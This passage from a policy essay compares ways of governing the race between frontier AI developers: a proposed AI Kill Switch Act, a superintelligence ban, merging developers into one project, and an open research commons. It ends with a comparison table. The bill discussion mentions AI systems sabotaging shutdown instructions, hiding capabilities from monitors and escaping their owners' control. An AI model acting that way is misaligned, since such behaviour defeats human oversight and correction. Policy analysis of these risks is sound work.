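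The company would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days. These include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding what it can do from the people monitoring it, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

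The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, which is what Anthropic earned in about two and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. A company that expected to lose its place in the race might pay that. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

The bill would probably not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens in structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Congress could fix this by extending the bill to internal models and to any test that affects someone outside the company.

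The bill defines loss of control very broadly, as any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could include both an AI that escaped its owner's control and one that booked the wrong flight. A reasonable secretary would respect the proportionality requirement, and the court might step in if a secretary did not, but a hostile official would still have plenty of incidents to choose from. The bill also leaves export controls unchanged, so an administration could repeat the order of 12 June without using any of these procedures.

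A shutdown power limits how long harm lasts but does little about the race, because it takes effect only after something has gone wrong. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November, and he wants to pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January. It was still in committee in late November.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules for it. A company that broke the ban could lose its right to exist, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Every American developer would have to stop at the same time, so none would lose its place to another. The bill would also target the prize they compete for. In Gan's model, removing the contest for the prize reduced the danger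 more than anything else did.

However, the bill would treat an AI system as superintelligent if it could match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that models already on sale fit that description. A ban that people thought was about future machines might then lead to a legal fight over existing products.

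Foreign developers are the other difficulty. If they were eight months behind when an American pause began, they would catch up in eight months at their current speed, or in 16 if they slowed to half speed because they had less to copy. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but neither is certain to work in time. Open models are especially difficult to control. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right choke points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

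Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Fortune wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

### Fewer developers, or only one

Governments could also reduce the number of competing developers. Gan found that fewer competitors meant less danger, and so did Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A government could allow mergers, issue only a few licences, or combine the leading companies into one public project, whose managers would face no domestic rival.

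Davidson and Hadshar, who both worked on the argument about AI-enabled coups, ask whether Western countries should merge their AGI development into a single project. They expect this would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete for resources and credit, and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies without merging them. Competing companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

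Merging the American projects could ease or intensify a race with China. Pooling chips might extend the United States' lead enough to allow a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American models. Politicians would also find it difficult to stop a project they had justified as a way to beat China. The effect on security is also uncertain, because there would be fewer systems to protect, but a single project would be a much more attractive target.

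Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have both the skill and the motive to expose the project's misconduct, or comparable models to resist it with. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. A government could reduce this concentration of power by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby. But the people in charge could reverse those policies, whereas a company with rivals must sell good products to survive, whatever its leaders would prefer.

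Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. Much depends on how likely an accident is without a merger. If merging removes a fifth of the accident risk but raises the chance that someone seizes power from 1% to 4%, the combined risk rises from 11% to 12% for someone who puts the accident risk at 10%, but falls from 31% to 28% for someone who puts it at 30%. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, and they also doubt that merging would reduce it much.

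Konwinski proposes the opposite, an open research commons. Governments, philanthropists and companies would give independent scientists large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. He compares this to the open protocols of the early internet, which anyone could build on without permission. On safety, he argues that researchers find mistakes by checking each other's work, which they can't do if they have to join a secretive company to see the systems that matter.

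This is a strong argument for letting outsiders study frontier models and a weaker one for letting them build and publish new ones. Published findings give no single company a private lead, but they can speed up every company that reads them, and nobody can recall published weights. A commons that trained frontier models would also be another competitor, although Konwinski does not expect it to match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would be safest if it concentrated on testing and understanding existing models. A government could require developers to give the commons access to their models as a condition of selling their products.

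### How the tools compare

The table's assessments are based on how each tool's supporters or its current text describe it. The tools that would bind developers most tightly are mostly the ones a government could most easily abuse.

| Tool | Binds all rivals? | Can outsiders check it? | Works across borders? | Limits abuse by the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure laws** | Partly. Thresholds leave gaps | Partly. Officials rely on what companies report | Partly. They reach foreign firms that sell locally | Mostly. American officials can't block a model under them, but European ones can |
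| **Compulsory testing before release** | Yes, above a size threshold | Yes for released models, poorly for internal ones | Partly. It misses models people download from abroad | Only with narrow grounds and quick appeals |
| **Current US early-access framework** | No | No. It is secret | No | No |
| **Strict liability** | Yes, up to what each can pay | Yes, in court, after the harm | Only where victims can collect | Yes. Courts decide |
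| **Compulsory insurance** | Yes, if the law covers every large developer | Yes, by insurers | Poorly | Mostly |
| **Compute tax** | Yes, for chips used in the country | Yes for the amount of computing, poorly for its purpose | No, unless other countries tax it too | Mostly, if everyone pays the same rate |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Only large commercial developers | Yes, through audits and inspections | Poorly, and not for downloaded models | Partly. It allows appeals but defines incidents broadly |
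| **Ban and pause** | Yes, within the country | Only with close inspection | No, without a treaty | Doubtful. A new agency would have very wide powers |
| **Single public project** | Yes, by absorbing domestic rivals | Poorly. The state would be checking itself | No | No |
| **Open research commons** | No | Yes. It publishes its work | Yes. Anyone can use the results | Yes, if its funding is independent |
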